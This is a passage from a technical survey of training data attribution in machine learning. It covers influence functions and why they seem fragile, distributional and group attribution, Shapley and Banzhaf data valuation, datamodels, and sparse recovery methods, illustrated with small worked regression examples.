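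More generally, gradient descent on a quadratic objective converges to the minimum closest to its starting point, as Bae, Ng and colleagues explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). The curvature along $\theta_2$ is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse and, as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes, there is no unique response to a change in weights.

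### Error from the data and error from chance

Write $D$ for the training set and $\xi$ for all the random choices in a run. For a prediction $\hat y$ of a true value $y$, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E[\hat y]-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E_\xi[\hat y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(\hat y\mid D)\big].$$

The first part is systematic error, the second is the spread from drawing a different dataset, and the third is the spread between runs on the same dataset. Suppose the label in the example above has noise of variance 0.25. At (1, 1), the data contribute 0.25 to the error and the random initial value contributes 1. Averaging the predictions of ten runs reduces the initial value's contribution to 0.1 but leaves the 0.25 unchanged.

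The same distinction applies to attribution. With $\xi$ included, the measurement is $f(w,\xi)$. Let $w'$ be the weights with one example removed. We can then ask what this run would have become under the same random choices, which is

$$f(w',\xi)-f(w,\xi),$$

or how a fresh run would change on average, which is

$$\mathbb E_\xi[f(w',\xi)]-\mathbb E_\xi[f(w,\xi)].$$

Averaged over $\xi$, the single-run effect equals the average-run effect, but its value in any one run can be far from that average. If the measurement has variance $\sigma^2$ both with and without the example, and the two measurements have correlation $\rho$ when the runs share $\xi$, the single-run effect has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Sharing $\xi$ therefore removes most of the noise while the two runs stay close, but almost none once they have diverged and $\rho$ is near zero.

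Explaining why a particular model made a mistake requires knowing each example's effect in that model's training run, while choosing data for the next model requires the average effect over runs. MAGIC estimates the single-run effect very accurately when training is short and smooth, but Lee and colleagues found near-zero rank correlations between seeds, so its estimates may be a poor guide to the average.

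Holding $\xi$ fixed is also difficult. If the batch size stays the same, deleting an example moves all the later ones forward in the sequence, which changes the batches. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give this as one reason to study the distribution of trained models instead. Setting the example's weight to zero keeps the other examples in their original batches, but the runs can still diverge.

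### The finding of fragility

Koh and Liang used influence functions successfully on a small convolutional network, which left open whether they would work on other networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi tested a range of other networks and found that influence functions were often unreliable.

Their cleanest experiment used Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent, then removed one example at a time and trained for 7,500 more steps from the parameters already found. For a network with a single hidden layer of five units and weight decay, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97. Without weight decay, the correlation was 0.508, and the Hessian was singular, so they had to add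 damping of 0.001 to invert it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also lower in much deeper networks.

Basu and colleagues measured how far the parameters actually moved and found that the first-order estimate was badly off where correlations were low. They linked the estimates' decline in deeper networks to rising curvature. On larger networks, the quality of the estimates varied a lot between test points. On ImageNet, they suspected that the reference was unreliable too, because the results of leave-one-out retraining were noisy.

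Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause still unclear. They revisited the earlier experiments and examined the validation metrics and procedures, since a flaw in either the test or the method can produce a poor score.

### Five steps from retraining to the formula

Bae and colleagues replied that influence functions in deep networks approximate a quantity well, but that this quantity is not the result of leave-one-out retraining. They went from retraining to the influence-function formula in five steps and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs.

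- Start retraining from the trained parameters $\theta^s$ instead of the original initial parameters. With many minima, the two can end in different places. This is the warm-start gap.
- Add a penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$ for moving away from $\theta^s$. Damping the Hessian has the same effect on the estimate as this penalty. The resulting change is the proximity gap.
- Replace the training loss by one that $\theta^s$ already minimises. Most networks stop early, so plain retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. This is the non-convergence gap.
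- Replace the response to the removal by its first-order approximation, which adds linearisation error.
- Solve the linear system approximately, which adds solver error.

After the first three steps, the objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nD_j\big(f_\theta(x_j),f_{\theta^s}(x_j)\big)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z_i;\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output and $\varepsilon=-1/n$ stands for removal, as before. The function $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence. With $\ell_j(u)$ for the loss on example $j$ when the output is $u$,

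$$D_j(u,v)=\ell_j(u)-\ell_j(v)-\nabla\ell_j(v)^\top(u-v).$$

For squared loss this is $(u-v)^2$, so the first term keeps the predictions close to the current ones. Bae and colleagues call the minimiser, as a function of $\varepsilon$, the proximal Bregman response function.

If the loss is convex in the outputs, the first and last terms are never negative, and both are zero at $\theta^s$. So $\theta^s$ minimises the objective at $\varepsilon=0$ even if training stopped early. The derivation of the influence function then works, and gives

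$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^s),\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_jJ_j^\top\nabla^2\ell_j\,J_j .$$

$J_j$ contains the derivatives of the outputs on $x_j$ with respect to the parameters. The matrix $G$, called the Gauss–Newton Hessian, leaves out the curvature of the network and so has no negative eigenvalues. Adding damping makes it invertible.

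In the example of fitting a line to three points, the fitted slope is 1.643. Removing (3, 6) without damping moves the proximal minimum to 1.000, the same slope that retraining gives. If training had stopped at a slope of 1.5, the proximal minimum would be 0.6, while full retraining on the other two points would still give 1.000. The proximal objective keeps predictions close to those of the unfinished model instead of fitting the labels, so it does more than subtract the effect of training for longer.

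Bae and colleagues trained networks on a tenth of MNIST and removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates of the change in test loss and each of three references. Retraining from scratch used the same initial parameters as the original run.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | Proximal objective |
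|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The ordinary correlation with the proximal objective was at least 0.81 for every network, including LeNet. On every task tested, the first three gaps were larger than the linearisation and solver errors. For a small language model, stopping before convergence made the largest difference. For logistic regression with a penalty, all five gaps and errors were small.

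Stronger weight decay reduced all five, in line with Basu and colleagues' result. But wider networks had less linearisation error, so the first-order approximation itself doesn't seem to get worse with width. Stronger damping lowered the two errors but widened the proximity gap, so it brings the estimate closer to the proximal answer and may move it further from the result of retraining.

The proximal objective has since become a common reference. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as an answer to the poor results of the original formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses it to justify damped influence scores for choosing data, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates for groups of examples against it instead of against the reweighted training objective. A good match with this reference shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that a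 model trained without the example would behave as predicted.

### Why the predictions fade

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues prove in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) that the path of stationary points behind the influence function exists without convexity, as long as the Hessian is invertible. They see the main problem in the training that follows a change in an example's weight, because nothing guarantees that this training ends on that path.

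The point where the path starts need not be a minimum either. In experiments with a ResNet, the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian was about −5, while the regularisation was of the order of 0.0001, far too weak to make the curvature positive.

To see how far two runs can separate, suppose both start from the same parameters and use the same batches, but the loss differs slightly, by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the losses and gradients change at a limited rate, given by a constant $A$, the distance after $T$ steps is at most

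$$C\varepsilon\,S_T\big(1+e^{2AS_T}\big),\qquad S_T=\sum_{t<T}\eta_t ,$$

where $C$ limits the direct effect of $\varepsilon$ on the gradients. A small difference pushes the parameters apart, the gradients at the two positions then differ, and this pushes them further apart. The exponential makes the bound look pessimistic, but the measured distances did grow exponentially. For BERT, a language model that Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, the growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of $S_T$ after a faster initial phase. Increasing $S_T$ by 0.01 thus multiplied the distance by a factor between about 1.3 and 3.7.

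A first-order estimate is accurate only while the parameter change is small, so it should get worse as the parameters of the runs move further apart. To test this, Schioppa and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint with the weight of one training example lowered, and repeated this for 32 training examples. After every step, they compared the influence scores with the changes in loss on 16 test examples. All runs used the same batch order and the same random numbers for dropout, which switches off random units during training. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and oscillated around zero. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it never got as high and declined steadily.

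They conclude that influence functions can only predict the result of a limited number of further training steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them. They also tried a use that fits this limit, which was correcting a wrong prediction on a test example. They took the 50 training examples that most supported the prediction, relabelled them with the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. On BERT this corrected errors far more reliably than relabelling random examples that had the wrongly predicted label. On the ResNet the success rate rose by only 2% on average.

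### Attribution over a distribution of models

In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' distributional version of attribution, a dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models rather than a single model. Any measurement on the trained model therefore has a distribution too. Removing an example changes these distributions, and the change can be quantified in several ways.

Mean influence is the difference between the two average measurements. Variance influence is the increase in variance. Wasserstein influence is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. When the measurement is a single number, we can estimate this distance by taking the same number of results from each distribution, sorting each set, pairing the results in order, and computing the root mean square of the differences.

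These criteria can pick out different examples even in a tiny regression. In the two-parameter model from before, example A has input (1, 0) and label 1, and example B has input (0, 1) and label 0. Training on both gives $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$, so every run predicts $1\times1+2\times0=1$ at the query (1, 2). Without A, $\theta_1$ keeps its random initial value, and without B, $\theta_2$ does.

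| Example removed | Prediction at (1, 2) | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\theta_1^{\text{initial}}$ | −1 | +1 | 1.41 |
| B | $1+2\,\theta_2^{\text{initial}}$ | 0 | +4 | 2.00 |

Unlike A, B has zero mean influence, but Wasserstein influence ranks it first. B's label agrees with the average initial value, so training on B leaves the average prediction unchanged but stops the prediction from varying between runs. For example, in a run where $\theta_2$ starts at 1.5, removing B raises the prediction by 3.

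To predict the new distribution without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full dataset and unroll each run to get its own derivative $r_T$. They then shift each model by its estimated response to the removal and use the shifted models as approximate samples from the distribution without the example. They tested this by removing a group of examples from the training data of a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Models retrained without the group made predictions closer to those of the shifted models than to those of the original models, both on average and in Wasserstein distance.

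### Influence functions without convexity

Unrolling is expensive over long runs, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions can replace it if training lasts long enough. Suppose that stochastic gradient descent converges to a local minimum $\theta^*$, which can be one of many. The derivative from unrolling then approaches

$$-H^+\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta^*)+r_{\text{flat}},\qquad H\,r_{\text{flat}}=0 .$$

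The pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts the Hessian along curved directions and maps flat ones to zero. The first term is therefore the influence function at the minimum that run reached. Shifting each trained model by its own influence estimate should approximate the new distribution, except for movement along flat directions. This movement depends on the history of the run and may never converge. It is zero in generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression.

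The theorem doesn't require convexity, but it has several other conditions:

- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and don't change too abruptly, and the parameters and their derivatives stay bounded during training.
- The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- At a minimum, the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions. Otherwise the derivative grows without limit.
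- The non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minima don't come arbitrarily close to zero.
- Gradient flow that starts near the minima converges to them uniformly, along paths of limited length.

These conditions are much weaker than strong convexity, but real training can still violate them. Without weight decay, for example, the logistic loss on perfectly separable data has no finite minimum, so the parameters grow forever. If training approaches a saddle point instead of a minimum, the derivative is expected to diverge. Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet had an eigenvalue near −5, so it had not reached a minimum.

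The result also concerns derivatives, which describe small changes in weight, whereas removing an example is a large change. In the regression with A and B, the fitted model has zero error on both examples, so both gradients are zero and the influence function predicts no change. Unrolling gives the same answer in the limit, because long training fits the example exactly at any positive weight. The example stops constraining the parameter only when its weight is zero, so the measurement stays constant as the weight falls and jumps when it reaches zero. A penalty or early stopping smooths out this jump, but more training runs wouldn't help the estimate predict it.

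Kreer, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, avoid the singular Hessian in another way. They replace the single trained model by a probability distribution over parameters. If the density is proportional to $p_0(\theta)\exp\!\big(-\sum_iw_i\ell(z_i;\theta)\big)$, where $p_0$ doesn't depend on the data, differentiating the average measurement with respect to one weight gives

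$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\mathbb E[\phi(\theta)]=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z_i;\theta),\phi(\theta)\big).$$

If parameter settings with low loss on the training example also tend to have low loss on the query, giving the example more weight lowers the average query loss. The formula doesn't require an inverse or a unique minimum. But the distribution comes from Bayes' rule rather than repeated training, so its averages may differ from those of actual training runs.

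### Noisy or broken?

In a conference poster on the distributional work, Mlodozeniec and Reid argue that influence functions seemed to predict leave-one-out effects poorly because earlier tests used too few training runs. They report that the estimates do predict these effects when there are enough runs.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect of noise can be. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true average effects across training examples, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the measurement across runs on the same data. Suppose we retrain $K$ times without each example and compare every average with the same baseline. Even a perfect prediction of the average effects then has an expected correlation with the measured ones of only about

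$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/(K\tau^2)}} .$$

If $\sigma$ is ten times $\tau$, this is 0.10 with one run per example, 0.71 with 100 runs and 0.95 with 1,000. Removing one example usually has a tiny effect on a given query, so a ratio of ten or more is plausible.

Much of the earlier evidence fits this explanation. Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which probably had little effect, and retrained once for each. With 20 removals, correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 are compatible with zero, so we can't tell from their results for retraining from scratch whether the estimates were useless or were good but hidden by noise. Koh and Liang found a high correlation, but they tested only the examples with the largest estimated influence, where the signal was strongest. Basu and colleagues' remark about noisy retraining on ImageNet also fits this explanation.

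On Iris, the correlation fell to 0.508 without weight decay, even though there was almost no randomness to average away. Full-batch gradient descent has no data order, and the retraining started from the trained parameters. Damping, flat directions and the first-order approximation are more likely causes than randomness, and extra runs wouldn't remove them.

Schioppa and colleagues also held the random choices fixed, and their predictions still became less accurate as training went on. This shows that influence functions fail to predict the result of one particular run after many steps. It is weaker evidence about the average over runs, because once two runs diverge chaotically, the difference between them behaves much like noise and could cancel over many seeds. They did not test this by averaging the loss changes over fresh runs.

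Mlodozeniec and Reid used influence functions to decide which training examples to drop when training vision transformers, a type of image network. Distributional influence worked better than influence computed with all the randomness fixed, which gives the distributional view some indirect support. Noise is therefore a good explanation for many of the near-zero correlations with single retrained models, but a low correlation in a test without randomness is still evidence against the estimate.

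## Groups of examples and the division of credit

Removing a group of examples usually has a larger effect than removing one, so the effect is easier to distinguish from chance differences between training runs. But a group's effect is generally not the sum of its members' effects. Scores for individual examples are therefore not enough to predict a group's effect, and there is more than one way to divide the credit for a result among the examples.

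### Effects that do not add

For the line $y=\theta x$ fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), we already have the exact effect of removing each point alone. Here are the effects of removing two points at once.

| Points removed | Sum of the single effects | Actual change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | +0.307 | +0.357 |
| (1, 1) and (3, 6) | −0.593 | −0.643 |
| (2, 2) and (3, 6) | −0.386 | −0.643 |

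The sum in the last row is wrong because it includes +0.257 for removing (2, 2), which has that effect only while (3, 6) is present. Without (3, 6), the other two points lie on a line of slope 1, so removing (2, 2) as well changes nothing.

Duplicates make the problem worse. Suppose the training set contains ten copies of (3, 6) along with the other two points. The slope is then 1.947, and removing one copy lowers it by only 0.006 because nine identical copies remain. Removing (1, 1) changes the slope by 0.010 and removing (2, 2) changes it by 0.042, so each copy appears to be the least important point in the set. Yet removing all ten copies lowers the slope by 0.947, which is 17 times the sum of their individual effects.

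### Influence functions for groups

People usually estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the influence-function estimates for its members. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this on logistic regressions fitted to five datasets. From each dataset they chose 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the task hard, they included groups of similar examples and groups whose members all strongly influenced the same test prediction. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99. But the estimated sizes were often far off, and usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

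As with single examples, the estimate is too small because removal takes away curvature. For $k$ copies of one example in a linear classifier, Koh and colleagues show that a Newton step gives the summed estimate divided by $1-kh$, where $h$ is the leverage of one copy. The same formula is exact for our least-squares line. Each of the ten copies of (3, 6) has a leverage of 0.095, so the divisor is 0.053. Dividing the summed estimate of −0.050 by 0.053 gives the true change of −0.947.

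This correction is small when many of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones and large when few do. Koh and colleagues used this variation to construct artificial datasets on which the estimates rank groups badly, and others on which some estimates have the wrong sign. Their theory therefore doesn't guarantee the high correlations, which are an empirical finding about the datasets they tested. They left open whether neural networks behave in the same way.

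They also looked at groups that arise naturally. In a medical dataset where simple rules supplied the labels, rules that labelled more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict that worker's influence.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining. They keep the usual estimate of how the parameters move, but expand the measurement to second order. With $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$, this adds the following term to the estimate for a group $S$:

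$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^\top H_\phi\,u_j .$$

Here $H_\phi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measurement. In logistic regression, two similar examples usually contribute a positive amount if their labels agree and a negative amount if they differ. For groups of similar examples, the extra term raised the rank correlation with retraining in all six combinations of model and dataset, by up to 0.67. Plain influence functions had correlations near zero in the harder cases.

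The term accounts for only one source of non-additivity, though. The slope of our line is a linear function of the parameters, so $H_\phi$ is zero and the extra term vanishes. The errors in the table above come entirely from how the parameters respond to removal. An earlier second-order correction by Basu, You and Feizi accounts for that response, but it was unstable in Heo and colleagues' tests.

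### The Shapley value

Some uses of attribution require a number for each example even though the effects don't add. Anyone paying for data, for example, has to split a fixed sum. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players, gives shares that always add up to the total. Ghorbani and Zou's *What is your data worth?* (2019) and Jia, Dao and colleagues' *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) applied it to training data. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes it as increasingly a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in areas such as healthcare.

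Let $v(S)$ be the measurement on a model trained only on the subset $S$ of the training set $D$. The Shapley value of example $i$ is

$$c_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

An equivalent method is to add the examples one at a time, record how much the measurement changes when example $i$ is added, and average that change over all possible orders. Our three points have six possible orders, and the measurement $v$ is the fitted slope, set to zero when there are no data.

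| Order of arrival | Change from (1, 1) | Change from (2, 2) | Change from (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 6) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.643 |
| (1, 1), (3, 6), (2, 2) | 1.000 | −0.257 | 0.900 |
| (2, 2), (1, 1), (3, 6) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.643 |
| (2, 2), (3, 6), (1, 1) | −0.049 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| (3, 6), (1, 1), (2, 2) | −0.100 | −0.257 | 2.000 |
| (3, 6), (2, 2), (1, 1) | −0.049 | −0.308 | 2.000 |
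| Average (Shapley value) | 0.300 | 0.196 | 1.146 |

The three values sum to 1.643, the slope of the full fit.

Shapley's theorem shows that no other rule meets four conditions, which *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) states for data as follows:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two examples that make the same difference to every subset get the same value.
- Dummy player: an example that never makes a difference gets zero.
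- Additivity: if the measurement is a sum of two others, each example's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Ghorbani and Zou list only the last three and state that these determine the formula up to a constant factor. But the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, also satisfies those three. It gives our points 0.213, 0.109 and 1.059, which are not proportional to the Shapley values and add up to only 1.380. The uniqueness claim therefore requires efficiency as well.

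The Shapley value of (1, 1) is positive, but its leave-one-out contribution, the slope with the point minus the slope without it, is −0.049. Both are computed exactly. The leave-one-out contribution measures the effect of adding the point to a fit that already has the other two, which lowers the slope slightly. The Shapley value averages the point's contribution over every order in which the three points can be added. All the positive credit for (1, 1) comes from the two orders in which it is added first and raises the slope from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out is therefore the better guide to deleting this point from the full dataset, while the Shapley value describes the point's share of the credit when the dataset is built from nothing.

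### Objections to Shapley credit

The number of training runs needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, and a thousand examples have about $10^{301}$ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead add the examples one at a time in randomly sampled orders. They stop following each order when the model's score comes within noise of the full-data score, and count all later changes as zero. This makes the calculation feasible for small models, but a single order can still require many training runs. It also skips mainly the examples added late in an order, whose effects most resemble those of leave-one-out removal.

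In their experiments, the estimates helped find bad data. They planted wrong labels in three datasets and found them faster by checking examples from the lowest value upwards than by using leave-one-out scores. For two of the three models, leave-one-out scores did about as well as checking at random. They also trained a skin-lesion classifier on 1,155 images from a web search. Dropping the images with negative values and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised accuracy on expert-labelled images from 29.6% to 37.8%. These results support using Shapley values to filter data, but they do not show that the shares are a fair basis for payment.

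The choice of baseline, $v(\emptyset)$, also affects the shares. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025) follows the common convention of setting it to zero. Zero is natural for ridge regression, because the penalty alone gives a slope of zero, but ordinary least squares has no defined slope without data. If we set the baseline slope to 1, each point's value falls by 1/3. The points then get −0.033, −0.137 and 0.813, so (1, 1) gets negative credit even though the fitted models haven't changed.

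Much of the average also comes from models that nobody would use, because the Shapley formula gives the same total weight to every subset size. With 50,000 examples, half of the weight is on models trained on less than half of the data, and 1% is on models trained on fewer than 500 examples. Beta Shapley, a variant, changes the weights of the subset sizes to reduce the variance of the estimates, but *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) notes that it loses the efficiency property. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) adds that the Shapley, Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values are all averages, so they can hide an example's extreme effect on a few rare subsets.

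Copying an example can also change the shares. Suppose two people each contribute one example, and either example alone is enough for a perfect model. Each person gets half of the credit. If one of them submits a second copy, there are three interchangeable examples, and that person's share rises to two thirds although the model is no better. Leave-one-out would give all three examples zero credit. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a participant in shared training can inflate its measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy.

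*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) lists the choices behind any such score: a learning algorithm, a performance metric and a set of axioms. Ghorbani and Zou don't propose paying people exactly the Shapley value of their data.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, also train on many subsets, but their aim is to predict the result of training on a new one. They train a network on each of many random subsets, record a measurement on the query, and fit a regression with one yes-or-no input per training example, which shows whether the subset included it. The simplest version is linear:

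$$\hat f(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i .$$

If we fit this formula to the slopes for all eight subsets of our three points, each point's coefficient is the average slope with that point minus the average slope without it. These coefficients are the Banzhaf values, 0.213, 0.109 and 1.059, and $\beta_0$ is 0.589. The fit accounts for 77% of the variance between subsets. Its largest error is for the empty set, where it predicts 0.589 instead of 0. For the full set it predicts 1.970 instead of 1.643. Feldman and Zhang estimated the same kind of difference when they measured memorisation by comparing networks trained with and without an image.

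For real data, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and 150,000 on random halves of a collection of satellite images. They measured the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the regression's coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Without this penalty, a regression on all 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks predicted margins for new subsets less well than a regression on 10,000 networks with the best penalty.

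On new random halves of CIFAR-10, predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with actual margins averaged over 100 networks. This figure pools all the test images, so some of the agreement reflects that some images are easier than others whatever the training subset. But the relationship also looked strong for the three images that were plotted individually.

Ilyas and colleagues also removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, including the images that seemed most important for a particular prediction. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removal was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite images. They then used the coefficients to look for small groups whose removal would make a network misclassify a given test image. For 20% of the CIFAR-10 test images they tried, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough, whereas the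 best competing method needed to remove more than 600.

A linear fit works well when each example has about the same effect in all the subsets of interest. Random halves of a large dataset make this likely, because each keeps roughly half of any large group of similar images, so the mix of other examples hardly varies. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) makes this condition precise by splitting $f$ into contributions from single examples, pairs and larger groups. It also gives a way to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting one.

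The size of the subsets determines which relationships a datamodel can find. If a training image has four near-copies, a random half of the data lacks all four only about 6% of the time, so the image's own effect rarely shows. A random tenth lacks all four about 66% of the time. For one test image, Ilyas and colleagues used a datamodel based on tenths to find a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel based on halves had missed. Small subsets are unrealistic as training sets, but they can reveal examples that substitute for each other in the full data.

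### Sparse recovery from few subsets

Training 300,000 networks is not feasible for large language models. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) reduces the number of subsets by assuming that only a few training examples matter for any one query. If only one of eight examples matters, three subsets are enough to find it. We number the examples from 0 to 7 in binary and, for each of the three digits, form the subset of examples that have a 1 in that position. Removing a subset changes the output only if it contains the influential example, so the three results give that example's number. Compressed sensing handles several influential examples whose effects differ in size. With $n$ examples of which $k$ matter, it needs on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ subsets. In its largest setting, *STRIDE* uses 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million examples.

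STRIDE also avoids retraining the model for these subsets. For each subset, it learns a small correction to the outputs of a frozen model, which improves the model's predictions on that subset and changes its other predictions as little as possible. It then measures how each correction changes the loss on the query, and finds a sparse set of individual scores that explains these changes.

STRIDE achieved a linear datamodelling score of 0.158 to 0.179 on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The best competing method reached 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models and needed too much computation for the largest. STRIDE took 9.9 hours, so it is practical, but its predictions are still weak. Its guarantee of exact recovery assumes that influence is sparse and that effects add, and real training only roughly satisfies both conditions. STRIDE also trains its corrections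 to behave additively, which makes the regression easier but means that the scores can't be used to detect interactions in the data.

### Choosing a group instead of ranking examples

The examples with the highest single scores may not form the best group, because they often resemble each other and their effects do not simply add. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, separately for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest influence gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection. The average rose to 66.9 when they chose examples one at a time, using their interaction term to lower the scores of candidates similar to those already chosen. On school mathematics problems, highest influence scored 19%, random selection 47% and the interaction method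 53%, but choosing the examples whose text most resembled the task scored 58%.

Tailor and colleagues build the same concern into the definition of a group's score. They ask how much the model's uncertainty about the query would increase if the group were missing. To have an uncertainty to measure, they replace the trained network by a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that gives each prediction a variance. If the variance at the query is $v$ with all the data and $v_{-S}$ without the group $S$, the information loss is

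$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{v_{-S}}{v}.$$

Suppose an unknown $\theta$ has variance 1 and the data are two separate measurements of it, each with noise of variance 1. The variance of $\theta$ falls to 1/2 after one measurement and 1/3 after both. Removing one measurement loses 0.20 nats of information, and removing both loses 0.55, more than twice as much. Each measurement alone seems dispensable, as with the copies of (3, 6).

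Information loss is hard to maximise over large groups, so Tailor and colleagues mostly use information gain, the drop in uncertainty when the model trains on the group alone. In the example, the first measurement adds 0.35 nats and the second adds only 0.20. A search that adds one example at a time therefore often selects a different kind of example over a second copy, which makes the selected group more diverse.

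The two criteria can favour different groups. Information loss gives a high score to a complete set of duplicates, while information gain gives a high score to varied examples. Tailor and colleagues prove that the two criteria agree when the observations are very noisy. In that limit, however, both reduce to a sum of single-example scores, so the proof doesn't cover the higher score that information gain gives to varied groups. Both scores depend on the inputs and not on the labels, so they can't distinguish a helpful example from a harmful one.

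### Deleting a whole type of data

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of whole groups of examples directly, using the language model with 152 million parameters that learned to add and then multiply. Starting from the checkpoint where it solved 17 of the 200 test problems, they trained it for eight passes through 25,600 blocks of text, leaving out 3,200 blocks in each run. In four of the conditions, the missing blocks were all the examples of one type of arithmetic text. They ran each condition with three random seeds.

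| Blocks removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Arithmetic written as code | 139 |
| Arithmetic described in words | 144 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 |

Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the problems with any of the three seeds. The same happened with smaller models of 86 million parameters, including ones that Lee and colleagues had first trained only on web text or only on code.

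The worked examples were also the only text in the same layout as the test problems, so removing them took away practice with the answer format as well as with arithmetic. Format had a large effect on these models' performance. Some solved up to 99% of a separate set of problems in a notation they knew, but none solved more than 2% of the same problems in plain English. The arithmetic facts give cleaner evidence, since they had neither the test's layout nor its two-step structure, and removing them still reduced the number of problems solved by 22 compared with random removal. The gain from removing web text is hard to interpret because the removal also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

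Rankings of single blocks had hardly agreed between seeds. Groups are more reproducible partly because of averaging. Suppose each block's effect has a part common to its type and an independent chance part that differs between runs. Over 3,200 blocks, the common parts add up while the chance parts mostly cancel, so the chance part of the total is about 57 times smaller relative to the common part than it is for one block.

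Substitution probably matters as well. When the model can learn the same thing from many blocks, the order of the data can determine which of them has the largest effect in a given run, but deleting the whole type removes all of them. Averaging alone doesn't explain the results, because the mean attribution score of each type over 100 steps was close to zero and changed sign between stages of training. Adding up those scores would not have predicted the model's complete failure without worked examples. The types with the most blocks among the extreme scores, helpful or harmful, were also the ones whose deletion did the most damage. With only four types of arithmetic text, though, a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

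## Which counterfactual question an attribution answers

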